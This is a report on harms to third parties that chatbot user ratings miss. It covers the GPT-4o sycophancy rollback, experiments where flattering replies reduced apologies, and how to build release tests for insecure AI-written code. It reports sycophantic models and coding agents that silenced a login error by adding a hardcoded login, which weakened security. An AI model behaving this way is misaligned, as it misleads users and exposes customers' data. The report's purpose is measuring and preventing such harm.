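# Harms to third parties that chatbot users' ratings miss, and how to detect them

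## What a user rating records and whom it leaves out

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that a company first trains on an enormous amount of text and then adjusts so that their answers suit users. Developers keep releasing new versions of these models, and they rely partly on user ratings to judge whether a new version is better than the old one. A user rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or any similar judgement by the person who made the request.

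A chatbot's answer often affects third parties, meaning people who did not ask for it and cannot rate it. Economists call harm to these people an external cost, a cost that falls on somebody outside the exchange that caused it. In the textbook example, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the laundry, so the price of the goods does not include that cost.

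A programmer may ask a chatbot for a login page and be satisfied because it works, even though a flaw lets an attacker read the customer database. The customers find out when their records leak. A chatbot may also cite a nonexistent article in a report, leaving a reader to waste an afternoon looking for it or, worse, to believe the claim without checking. A campaigner may like a persuasive message that a chatbot wrote and send it to ten thousand people, some of whom then believe something false. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay learns little, but the essay also harms classmates whose own work looks worse beside it, teachers who misjudge what the class can do, and employers who trust the grade.

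Any of these harms can grow when a model changes. A regression is a change for the worse in a model's behaviour, on a stated measure, from one version to the next. Suppose a new version writes insecure code slightly more often than the last one, but also writes code faster and with tidier comments. That is a regression in the share of programs with a security flaw, but the share of thumbs up may well rise.

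### Who rates, and when

The rating buttons sit next to the answer, so it is natural to press one just after reading it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and examined the interface feature by feature. About three quarters of respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the first. Only 29% had submitted a written comment. Users had to send a prompt before they could rate an answer, so people who only received the result could not rate it. Users also could not change a rating after submitting it, even if they later learned something that changed their mind.

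Evidence of third-party harm tends to emerge after the user has rated the response. A security hole can sit in a website for a year before anyone exploits it, and an invented reference can go unnoticed until an editor tries to look it up. In the interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, a user who later learned of such a problem could not retract a thumbs up.

The survey also asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote their most recent one. The most common motive was contributing to AI development, followed by remarking on their own use of the tool, reporting bugs and requesting features. Social or ethical concern about the output was the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had explicitly asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. The respondents were early adopters, mostly under 35 and mostly men, and Cooper and Zafiroglu do not claim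 that the sample represents ChatGPT's users, so the percentages are rough, but the facts about the interface don't depend on the sample.

Ratings are rare, too. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, 372 users took about 36,000 turns over nine weeks and rated around 200 of them, or 0.6%. The rate is even lower for Meta's assistant, where about one message in a thousand gets a heart, the "Love" reaction, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Those hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. A developer who judges a whole model by such signals is relying on a small, unrepresentative sample of what it does.

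Users' feedback still has value. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied users' written objections to answers, which contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They had language models revise faulty answers with and without seeing the objection. On 1,000 samples from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it; for a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then asked a stronger model to choose between the two revisions in pairs where only the one made with the objection had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the large model's pairs and 54% of the small model's.

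The exact numbers are uncertain. A model also decided whether each fault was gone, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, 0.81, on errors the team had planted, and the objections helped there too. So a developer who replaces users with an AI judge probably loses useful feedback. But users can object only if they notice that something is wrong, and the programmer with the working login page has noticed nothing.

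### How ratings shape the next version

The standard way to train a model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how a person would score any new answer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. Traditionally, the people comparing answers are annotators who follow written guidelines, but a developer can add ratings from ordinary users. This can work well for faults that users can see. For example, Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

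Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart from the user. They then trained versions of a chatbot on that prediction and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight given to the prediction. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. The version with the lighter weight on hearts drew 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with the heavier weight drew 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores, measured offline, fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the one that drew more hearts. Training that pushed too hard for hearts also produced a model that signed off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

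The heart-predicting model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people seldom reward an answer that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to offset this. When a chatbot declines to forge a reference letter, it protects whoever would have received the letter, but only the user who wanted the forgery can rate the refusal.

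Ratings can also decide whether an update goes out. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's predictions and the actual change in hearts in live tests of ten versions of the chatbot. They propose using the predicted score as a gate that blocks any update expected to lower user satisfaction on this measure. They add that the gate needs separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, since on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone. A gate built from ratings would also let through an update that users enjoy at somebody else's expense, because it stops only the updates that users would dislike.

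### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how user ratings misled the company. Before launching an update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks and had experienced staff try the model by hand. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

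OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on April 25. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them; in this case the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The ratings were one of several possible causes, and OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

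The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning everyone to the previous version on Monday. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

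OpenAI was monitoring user feedback among other signals, and it found the problem after two days of full release. This was possible because anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery in the conversation. The same users would not have seen a rise in the rate of security flaws.

OpenAI also explained that the safety tests that could block a launch at the time dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination, the invention of false facts and sources, more to track progress than to hold back a release. Neither category covers well the case of a well-meaning user whose work hurts somebody else. OpenAI said it would from then on treat behaviour such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

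### Better ratings, fewer apologies

Flattery mostly harms the person who receives it, so the April episode shows ratings diverging from users' own interests. The best evidence that ratings can also diverge from other people's interests comes from research on quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States and preregistered hypotheses and analyses.

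In two of the experiments, people read about a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum and imagined themselves as the person the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat with a model that the researchers had set up either to affirm what they had done or not to.

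Participants then rated how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Those who had received sycophantic answers were less willing, by about 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live chats. They also rated the answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, where the published comparison is with the less flattering model, they were about 13% more inclined to return to the same source with similar questions.

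A likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters in the non-sycophantic condition contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions and did not question the other person in the conflict. The harm to the friend or sister is inferred from the lower likelihood of an apology. The effect was smallest in the live chats, which are the closest of the three to ordinary use. The design also compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral version. The researchers chose the two behaviours they compared, whereas a developer would be comparing two releases of a product. Still, participants gave higher marks to the answers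 that left them less willing to make amends, so anyone choosing between those two models by rated quality would have picked the wrong one from the other person's point of view.

Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, ran an automated classifier over more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The classifier looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so got thumbs up more often than the average conversation. In a larger body of Claude conversations, the team found, among other patterns, that the chatbot confidently labelled absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic" on one side's account and wrote complete scripts for messages to partners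 and relatives.

The exceptions were conversations with signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, which were rated well below average. Often the sign was that the user said they regretted it. Ratings were above average when the user had adopted a false belief. Users mark down harm they have noticed by the time they rate, so harm to a third party lowers a rating only if the user learns of it before then.

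Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings covered whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer. A bias in the ratings also doesn't automatically end up in the model. When the team used a standard reward model, one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering answers did not change much. The reward model gave no real protection against such answers, but it was less skewed than the raw user ratings.

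### Two records that nothing joins

The technology behind chatbots, like the rating buttons, is designed around a single user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this the single-user assumption in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. The usual chat format has one role for human input, whoever is speaking, and preference training commonly reduces feedback to a single score that doesn't separately represent people who want different things. They define a non-user as someone who does not operate the assistant but whom it involves by handling information about them, picking them up on a microphone or camera, or exposing them to its outputs or actions.

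The review by Chen and colleagues covers 58 studies and 118 separate risks. The researchers who described these risks had built or tested a response to 32 of them, only proposed one for another 70, and recorded none for the remaining 16. Most of this literature is about shared accounts, leaked private information and assistants that take orders from the wrong person, and only two of the risks came from education. These counts show where researchers have looked, and Chen and colleagues warn against using them to measure how often harm occurs. On this evidence, researchers have done little to study people like the reader of an invented citation or the customer of an insecure shop.

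A developer that wanted to study harms to third parties would begin with excellent records of how its chatbot was used, but not of how that use affected other people. It knows which version it was running and when, and it often has the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing thumbs up or thumbs down stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and the company may use it for research and training after detaching it from the user's ID. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out. By default it does not train on content from business customers or from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. Much of the code and text that reaches strangers presumably passes through those business channels, so OpenAI's default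 training data may include the least material from the uses that affect the most third parties.

None of these records covers what happened after the conversation. The people who know are the customer whose card number was stolen, the reader looking for an article that does not exist, and the employer of a graduate who cannot do the work. They may not realize that a chatbot was involved, let alone which version.

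Even the developer's records can be hard to interpret on their own. Among the rated Claude conversations, potentially disempowering ones became more common from around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues had the dates, ratings and conversations but still could not say whether the cause was the new models, a different mix of users or a growing readiness to confide in a chatbot. Causes are even harder to trace for an insecure program or a false citation, because the developer's data does not include the harm. The developer knows the model version and the conversation, outsiders see the result, and no routine process links the two records.

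## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

Where a check looks for harm depends partly on who runs it, because developers have the conversations while outsiders see the damage. A release test compares the old and new versions of a chatbot on the same tasks before the new one reaches users. For example, a tester might ask both versions for a few thousand login pages and count the security flaws. A recipient test measures how an output affects the people who receive it, for instance by showing strangers a campaigner's message and then asking what they believe. A field count is a tally of harmful outputs found in the world, such as flaws in published software or invented references in journals.

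Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew much the same distinction in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They separate what a model produces, what happens to people who interact with it or see its output, and what it does to larger systems such as the economy or the press. For example, a tester can measure how often a model states falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who reads them and in what setting, and the effect on public trust depends on things like the presence of fact-checkers. The team surveyed the evaluations it knew of up to October 2023 and found that most assessed only the model's output.

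Time and money explain much of this. A script can run a release test overnight. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) want far more testing under real conditions, but they concede that it is inherently slower and more expensive because it needs participants, ethical safeguards and people who understand the setting.

| | Release test | Recipient test | Field count |
|---|---|---|---|
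| Cost | Low once the tasks and scoring exist | High, because people have to take part | Moderate to high, depending on how hard the flaws are to find |
| Speed | Hours or days, before launch | Weeks or months | Months or years after launch |
| Realism | Low: chosen tasks, no consequences | Medium: real people in an artificial setting | High: actual work in actual use |
| What it misses | Whether the flaw reaches or hurts anyone | Slow effects, and people outside the sample | Harm nobody has found, and usually which model caused it |

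A field count also suffers from dilution, because only part of what it counts came from the changed model.

### Following the effects past the first user

Whether a chatbot's output hurts anyone depends partly on how people check and use it. If the programmer's employer scans all new code for flaws, additional insecure login pages may never reach a customer. If the employer has just cut its security reviews because the chatbot's code looks tidy, even a small increase in insecure pages could do a lot of damage.

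Schwartz and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure a model's immediate outputs, the changes in people's work and decisions that follow, and longer-term results such as what a class has learned. They suggest recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their responses extra weight. That helps, but people who avoid chatbots aren't necessarily affected by other people's use of them. To test the effects of invented citations, for example, evaluators need people who read reports.

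Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, similarly argue that evaluations need to consider the software between a model and its effects. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would miss this, and testing the whole product might reveal the report but not which component caused it.

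The GPT-4o episode is a smaller example. OpenAI said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone testing the model with an empty memory would have missed those cases.

One objection is that the maker of a general-purpose model can't know every setting where people will use it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, accept this and leave effects that depend on the setting out of their survey. They scored how much detail evaluation reports gave on seven topics, including bias and privacy, that a developer can often assess without knowing the application. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The comparison somewhat favors outsiders, since a paper about bias will naturally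 describe its bias test in detail. Still, developers report little even on effects they could measure in-house.

A workable compromise is to run a release test on every update and use the slower methods to interpret the results. Recipient tests can show how much a change in output matters to people, and field counts can show whether the release test checks for the right flaws.

### Harmful compared with what?

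Suppose 44% of the programs a chatbot writes contain a security flaw. Whether the programmer's customers are worse off depends on what the programmer would have done without the chatbot. Copying code from a forum might have been worse, and hiring a security specialist would probably have been better.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice of comparison can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. A drug can look useful compared with a placebo but useless, or even harmful, compared with the existing treatment. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. So the chatbot reduces loneliness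 if it replaces YouTube but makes no difference if it replaces the stranger. It might do harm if it replaces an evening with friends, but the experiment didn't test that.

Tappin applies the same reasoning to Cheng and colleagues' research on quarrels. In one of their experiments, the less flattering chatbot had been told to regard the user's behaviour as unacceptable. Without a chatbot, many people would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might well have taken their side too.

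The choice of comparison also matters when measuring harm to third parties. According to Tappin, political chatbots have a consistently large effect on opinion compared with no message, but a smaller one compared with a written message. The evidence is mixed for comparisons with a video advertisement. The comparison is also unclear in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative systems that lead people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin could find no official explanation of what "otherwise" means.

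The right comparison for judging chatbots' overall effect is what people would actually have done instead. Tappin admits that this is hard to find out, partly because widespread chatbot use changes the alternatives. For example, the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a scheme for outside reviewers, calls for evidence that a system outperforms both the status quo and other alternatives. This is reasonable, but few developers could provide such evidence for every use of a general chatbot.

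Detecting a regression is much easier because it doesn't require knowing what the programmer would have done without a chatbot. The developer can give the previous and new versions identical tasks and compare the results. If the flaw rate rises from 44% to 48%, the new version is worse on that measure, even if both versions write safer code than the code on an average forum.

This simpler comparison has two weaknesses. First, ten updates in a row can each raise the share of flawed programs by one percentage point, which is too little for the test to detect, so the developer should also compare each new version with a fixed older one. Second, a release test measures the rate of flawed programs, not the total number. If the share falls from 44% to 40% while people generate twice as many programs, the number of flawed ones still rises by about 80%.

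### How many answers a release test needs

A rise from 44% to 48% sounds modest, but it means 40,000 more flawed programs in every million. To detect it, the tester has to choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The latter is the test's power. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new flaw rates, the number of answers needed from each version is:

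n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two sets of answers, here 0.2464 + 0.2496 = 0.496, and the squared difference is 0.0016. The result is just over 2,430, so about 2,440 answers per version are enough. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many answers. Rare harms also require many answers, with a rise from 1% to 1.2% taking about 42,700 per version to detect.

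This calculation assumes that each version gets its own random set of prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts is better, because some requests invite flaws from almost any model. If both versions stumble on the same difficult request, it adds noise to each score but not to the difference between them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula, which subtracts a term from the square brackets:

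2r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same prompt. The required number of prompts stays the same if r is zero and falls to about 1,220, each answered by both versions, if r is 0.5. In 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that sharing prompts cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one chatbot may resemble each other more closely than those models did, which would make the reduction larger.

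Repeating each prompt many times is a limited substitute for using more prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that a score depends both on which prompts the tester happened to pick and on whether the model happened to slip on a given try, and repeating prompts averages out only the slips. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

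Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the number of answers per prompt and c measures how alike the results for one prompt are. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI editing of large program files, ran each task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, which made the 13 runs equivalent to about one to five independent runs.

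In the login-page example, suppose each version gets its own 244 prompts and answers each one ten times. If c is 0.3, those 2,440 answers provide only as much information as about 660 independent ones. The smallest rise the test could reliably detect would then be nearly 8 points, instead of the 4 points detectable with 2,440 independent answers.

Similar prompts can make a test seem more conclusive than it is. Kotawala looked at two models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard. It seemed that 432 questions would be enough to establish the gap between them, but the gap came largely from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the number to 13,621. A chatbot update could easily make code worse in one programming language without affecting the others, so a tester should report results for each language as well as the average.

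The same arithmetic applies to recipient tests, except that each version requires 2,440 people instead of 2,440 answers. Sharing recipients between versions is also harder, because someone who has just read the old version's message is no longer a fresh reader for the new one.

### False alarms and missed harm

A developer will want to check more than login pages. Suppose it tests 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, on a new version that is no different from the old one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. After a few such updates, the people running the launch will learn to ignore alarms.

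The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of measures, leaving 0.25% for each. This stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect. With 2,440 answers per version, the chance of detecting the rise from 44% to 48% falls from 80% to about 41%, and getting back to 80% takes about 4,630 answers per version. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses somewhat fewer real changes.

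Any correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the tester ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, enforces this, so users can't correct only for the results that seem worth reporting. Checking the results every day and stopping when they look good also produces errors. In one of Kotawala's examples, a test that stays valid however often the results are checked needed 2.15 times as much data.

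It helps to name a few main measures before the test starts. With one measure for each of the four harms in this report, the test would need about 3,460 answers per version under the Bonferroni correction. If any other measure suggests a harm, the tester can repeat that test with new prompts, since false alarms rarely recur.

### Who sets the limit

A false alarm delays the developer's launch, while a missed regression harms the customers whose records leak. The usual settings accept a 5% risk of a false alarm but a 20% risk of a missed regression, which makes little sense from the customers' point of view.

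A developer can put the burden of proof on the new version by launching it only if the test rules out a rise in flaws above a limit set in advance. Suppose the old and new versions each give 2,440 answers, and 46% of each version's answers have flaws. An ordinary test finds no difference, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points either way. If the limit is a rise of 2 points, the test hasn't ruled out a larger rise, so the developer has to collect more answers before launching.

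Somebody still has to choose the 2 points. A developer could combine user ratings and the flaw rate in a weighted score, but then a large enough gain for users would always outweigh the harm, and the people harmed would have no say. A separate cap on the rise in each harm prevents this. The cap shouldn't be zero, because no finite test can rule out every tiny rise. It also shouldn't be so rigid that it blocks an update that makes the chatbot's code slightly worse but leads to far fewer invented citations.

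Statistics can't determine where to set the cap. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation centred on the people affected. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) finds few shared ways for affected communities to influence even what evaluations measure. The future victims of a data leak are hard to consult, so security specialists, journal editors and teachers may have to represent them.

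Whoever chooses the cap should write it down before seeing the results, along with the tasks, the scoring and the number of answers. Weidinger and colleagues would also keep the test away from the people who train the model, because a measure soon stops being a good one when developers train towards it.

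## Testing code for security flaws its requester does not see

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a web page where customers type in their email address to see their orders. The program has to turn that address into a database query, and the easiest way is to paste it straight in:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '<what the customer typed>'
```

The shop owner tries the chatbot's order lookup page, sees the right orders, and gives the answer a thumbs up. Some months later an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an email address. The first quotation mark closes the email field early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command and looks for orders where the email is blank or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the page lists everybody's orders. Security engineers call this SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the customer's text to the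 database separately from the command, and the fixed page looks the same to the shop owner.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found cruder mistakes on real websites. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write nearly all of it. On one site, the login page looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking a password, with a comment in the code to add the check later. In another project, the agent bypassed a login error by adding a second login with a fixed username and password. The error went away, so a rating at that moment would have rewarded the agent for making the site less safe. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws they found to fixes that weakened a security control.

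Requesters may also be overconfident about the code's security. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

### Choosing the tasks

The first step in a release test for code is to pick the tasks, which can be very small. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has run a series of these tests since July 2025. It asks models for short pieces of code in Java, JavaScript, Python and C#, and each task leaves room for one of four flaws: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (a web page runs code that an attacker typed into it) or log injection (an attacker's text forges entries in a program's records). There are five tasks for each pairing of language and flaw, or 80 in all, according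 to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). The prompts don't mention security, so the test measures what a model does by default.

Small tasks can't reveal flaws that appear only as a project grows. In one project that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open to anyone. To test for such flaws, Deng and colleagues took 70 of those they had found and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature again to see whether the flaw came back.

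With a short, non-expert request and a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Rewriting the request as a detailed technical specification raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification literally and used its own judgement less. Swapping Terra for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference (26.2%), but the rate was much higher with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna (39.5%).

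The wording of a request can matter far more than the model. Results from a test suite of careful specifications by professional engineers may be a poor guide to what happens when a shop owner types one line. The developer can draw on real requests, and it should settle the wording of the test prompts before generating any code, as Andročec did with 100 specifications for web applications.

### Generating the code and checking that it works

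A coding agent is a model plus software that lets it edit files, run commands and install things, and both parts change. During Andročec's experiment, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through ten releases while the model inside it stayed the same. Andročec limited the effect on the comparison by generating each pair of applications back to back. In 196 of the 200 pairs, both applications came from the same release. A developer testing a new model should hold the surrounding software fixed, then repeat the test with the combination that users will get.

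The agents' results also vary between runs. Deng and colleagues ran every combination of flaw and set-up three times, and in 22% of cases the flaw returned in some runs but not others. Generating the code is fast enough to repeat, since Andročec's 400 complete applications took 27.8 hours of agent time.

The next step is to check that the code works. Veracode reports whether the code is syntactically correct, which model-written code now nearly always is. Andročec built and started each application, and 386 of the 400 passed. Neither check shows that the program does what the requester wanted. A proper functional test of the order page would put sample orders in a database, enter a customer's address and check that the page returns the right orders.

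Without a functional test, a useless program can get a perfect security score. For example, a page that ignores all input is immune to SQL injection. An update that made a model more timid or worse at programming could therefore make its code look safer. But a functional test only covers expected behaviour, so the vulnerable order page passes when the test customer types an email address.

### Checking security with a scanner or an attack

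A scanner reads the code, or probes the running program, for patterns that usually indicate a flaw. Scanners are fast but raise many false alarms. Andročec's scanners produced 7,553 findings, 832 of which were probably artefacts of the test set-up. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the rest.

Andročec argues that scanner errors affect both sides of a comparison equally because the same scanners, with the same settings, examined every application. This is mostly true for a release test, which is why a noisy scanner can still detect a regression, but not if the new version writes a different kind of code. The scanners that read source code reported about seven findings per application in Python and JavaScript but only 0.6 in PHP, another web language. The gap reflects weaker scanning of PHP, not safer applications. One of the PHP scanners found four problems in 60 applications,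 and nothing checked the PHP applications for outdated packages. If an update made a chatbot choose PHP more often, the number of reported flaws would fall without making customers any safer.

A single total of security findings can also hide an increase in one kind of flaw. Andročec had agents generate each application with and without a paragraph of security requirements. Adding the paragraph cut findings by about a third, and high-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. But the applications also declared roughly twice as many outside packages, which brought more high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages. A developer should count findings in the agents' code separately from those in outside packages.

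Scanners also overlook serious flaws. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), a smaller study of 12 programs, confirmed 75 findings, and only manual testing revealed the most severe one.

The alternative is to attack the program. For the order page, the tester types `' OR '1'='1` and looks for other people's orders. If they appear, nobody can dismiss the result as a false alarm. This is a big advantage, judging by how many suspected flaws Deng and colleagues discarded when they tried it. Their AI auditors produced 11,150 reports, which were reduced to 2,125 distinct candidates. An agent then traced each candidate through the code and attempted a harmless attack on the live site, and two of the researchers reviewed what was left. They kept 1,186 candidates and discarded the other 44%.

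A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, since the tester may have tried the wrong attack. The result also depends on the attacker, now often an AI model too, because a more skilled attacker will find more flaws in the same code. If a developer upgrades its attacking model between chatbot releases, it has to use the upgraded model on the old chatbot's programs too, or the new chatbot will look worse than it is.

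The sensible approach is to scan every program, attack a random sample, including programs the scanner passed, and have a person examine a few by hand. The attacks on programs that passed matter most because they show whether the scanner misses more flaws in the new version's code than in the old version's.

### A lower flaw rate and more flawed programs

Suppose a developer gives two versions of a chatbot the same 1,000 tasks. Version A produces 600 working programs, and 45% of them have a security flaw. Version B produces 800, and 42% have a flaw.

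| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw found | 330 | 464 |
| Works, has a flaw | 270 | 336 |
| Does not work | 400 | 200 |

Ratings go up because four in five requests now succeed, up from three in five. The flaw rate goes down, but the number of programs that work well enough to publish and contain a security flaw rises by 66, or 24%.

Many benchmarks now report the share of tasks that end in a program that both works and is secure. This is a better measure than security alone, but it corresponds to the top row of the table, which improves by 41%. The middle row covers the customers whose records leak. The results of a release test should include all three rows.

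Whether version B exposes more people depends on what users did after version A failed. If they gave up, those 400 programs never existed, and B produced 66 more flawed programs than A. If they kept asking until everything worked, and the flaw rates stayed the same, A would produce 450 flawed programs and B 420, so B would be safer. The two versions would produce equal numbers of flawed programs if users eventually finished about 69% of the failed tasks. The developer can roughly estimate the true figure from its logs by checking how often users carry on after a failure and get a working program.

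Comparing the two versions on the tasks both solved can show where an increase in flawed programs comes from. Suppose version B solved all 600 of A's tasks, leaving flaws in 240 (40%), and solved another 200 that A could not, leaving flaws in 96. Then B writes safer code than A on the tasks A could solve, and the whole increase comes from programs that A couldn't write. More training on secure coding would help a bit, but a compulsory scan before anything goes online would probably help more, since the new programs are likely to be the more complicated ones.

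### What the tests have found

In Veracode's tests, the average share of tasks on which models produced secure code hardly changed for a year. It was about 55% in the spring of 2026. By the summer, the average across four rounds of testing and more than 100 models was 56%, according to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*.

In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average score had reached 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first with 73%. That was one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had given GPT-5 Mini a year earlier and called the highest score to date. Veracode (2026) nonetheless presented the 73% as a jump from a previous high of 68%, which was the best score that summer.

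The average is hard to interpret too. Vonk (2026), a software developer who analyzed the October results in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Some of the gain may come from newer models joining the list. The results by type of flaw barely changed. The pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, while log injection stayed at about 12%, SQL injection at about 83% and weak cryptography at about 87%. Those four rates rose by just over one point on average, while the overall average rose by six. A different weighting might explain the gap, but Vonk found no explanation in what Veracode published.

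The differences between types of flaw make sense. Avoiding cross-site scripting usually means choosing a safe function over an unsafe one, which a model can learn from recent code, whereas preventing log injection requires tracing text through the whole program.

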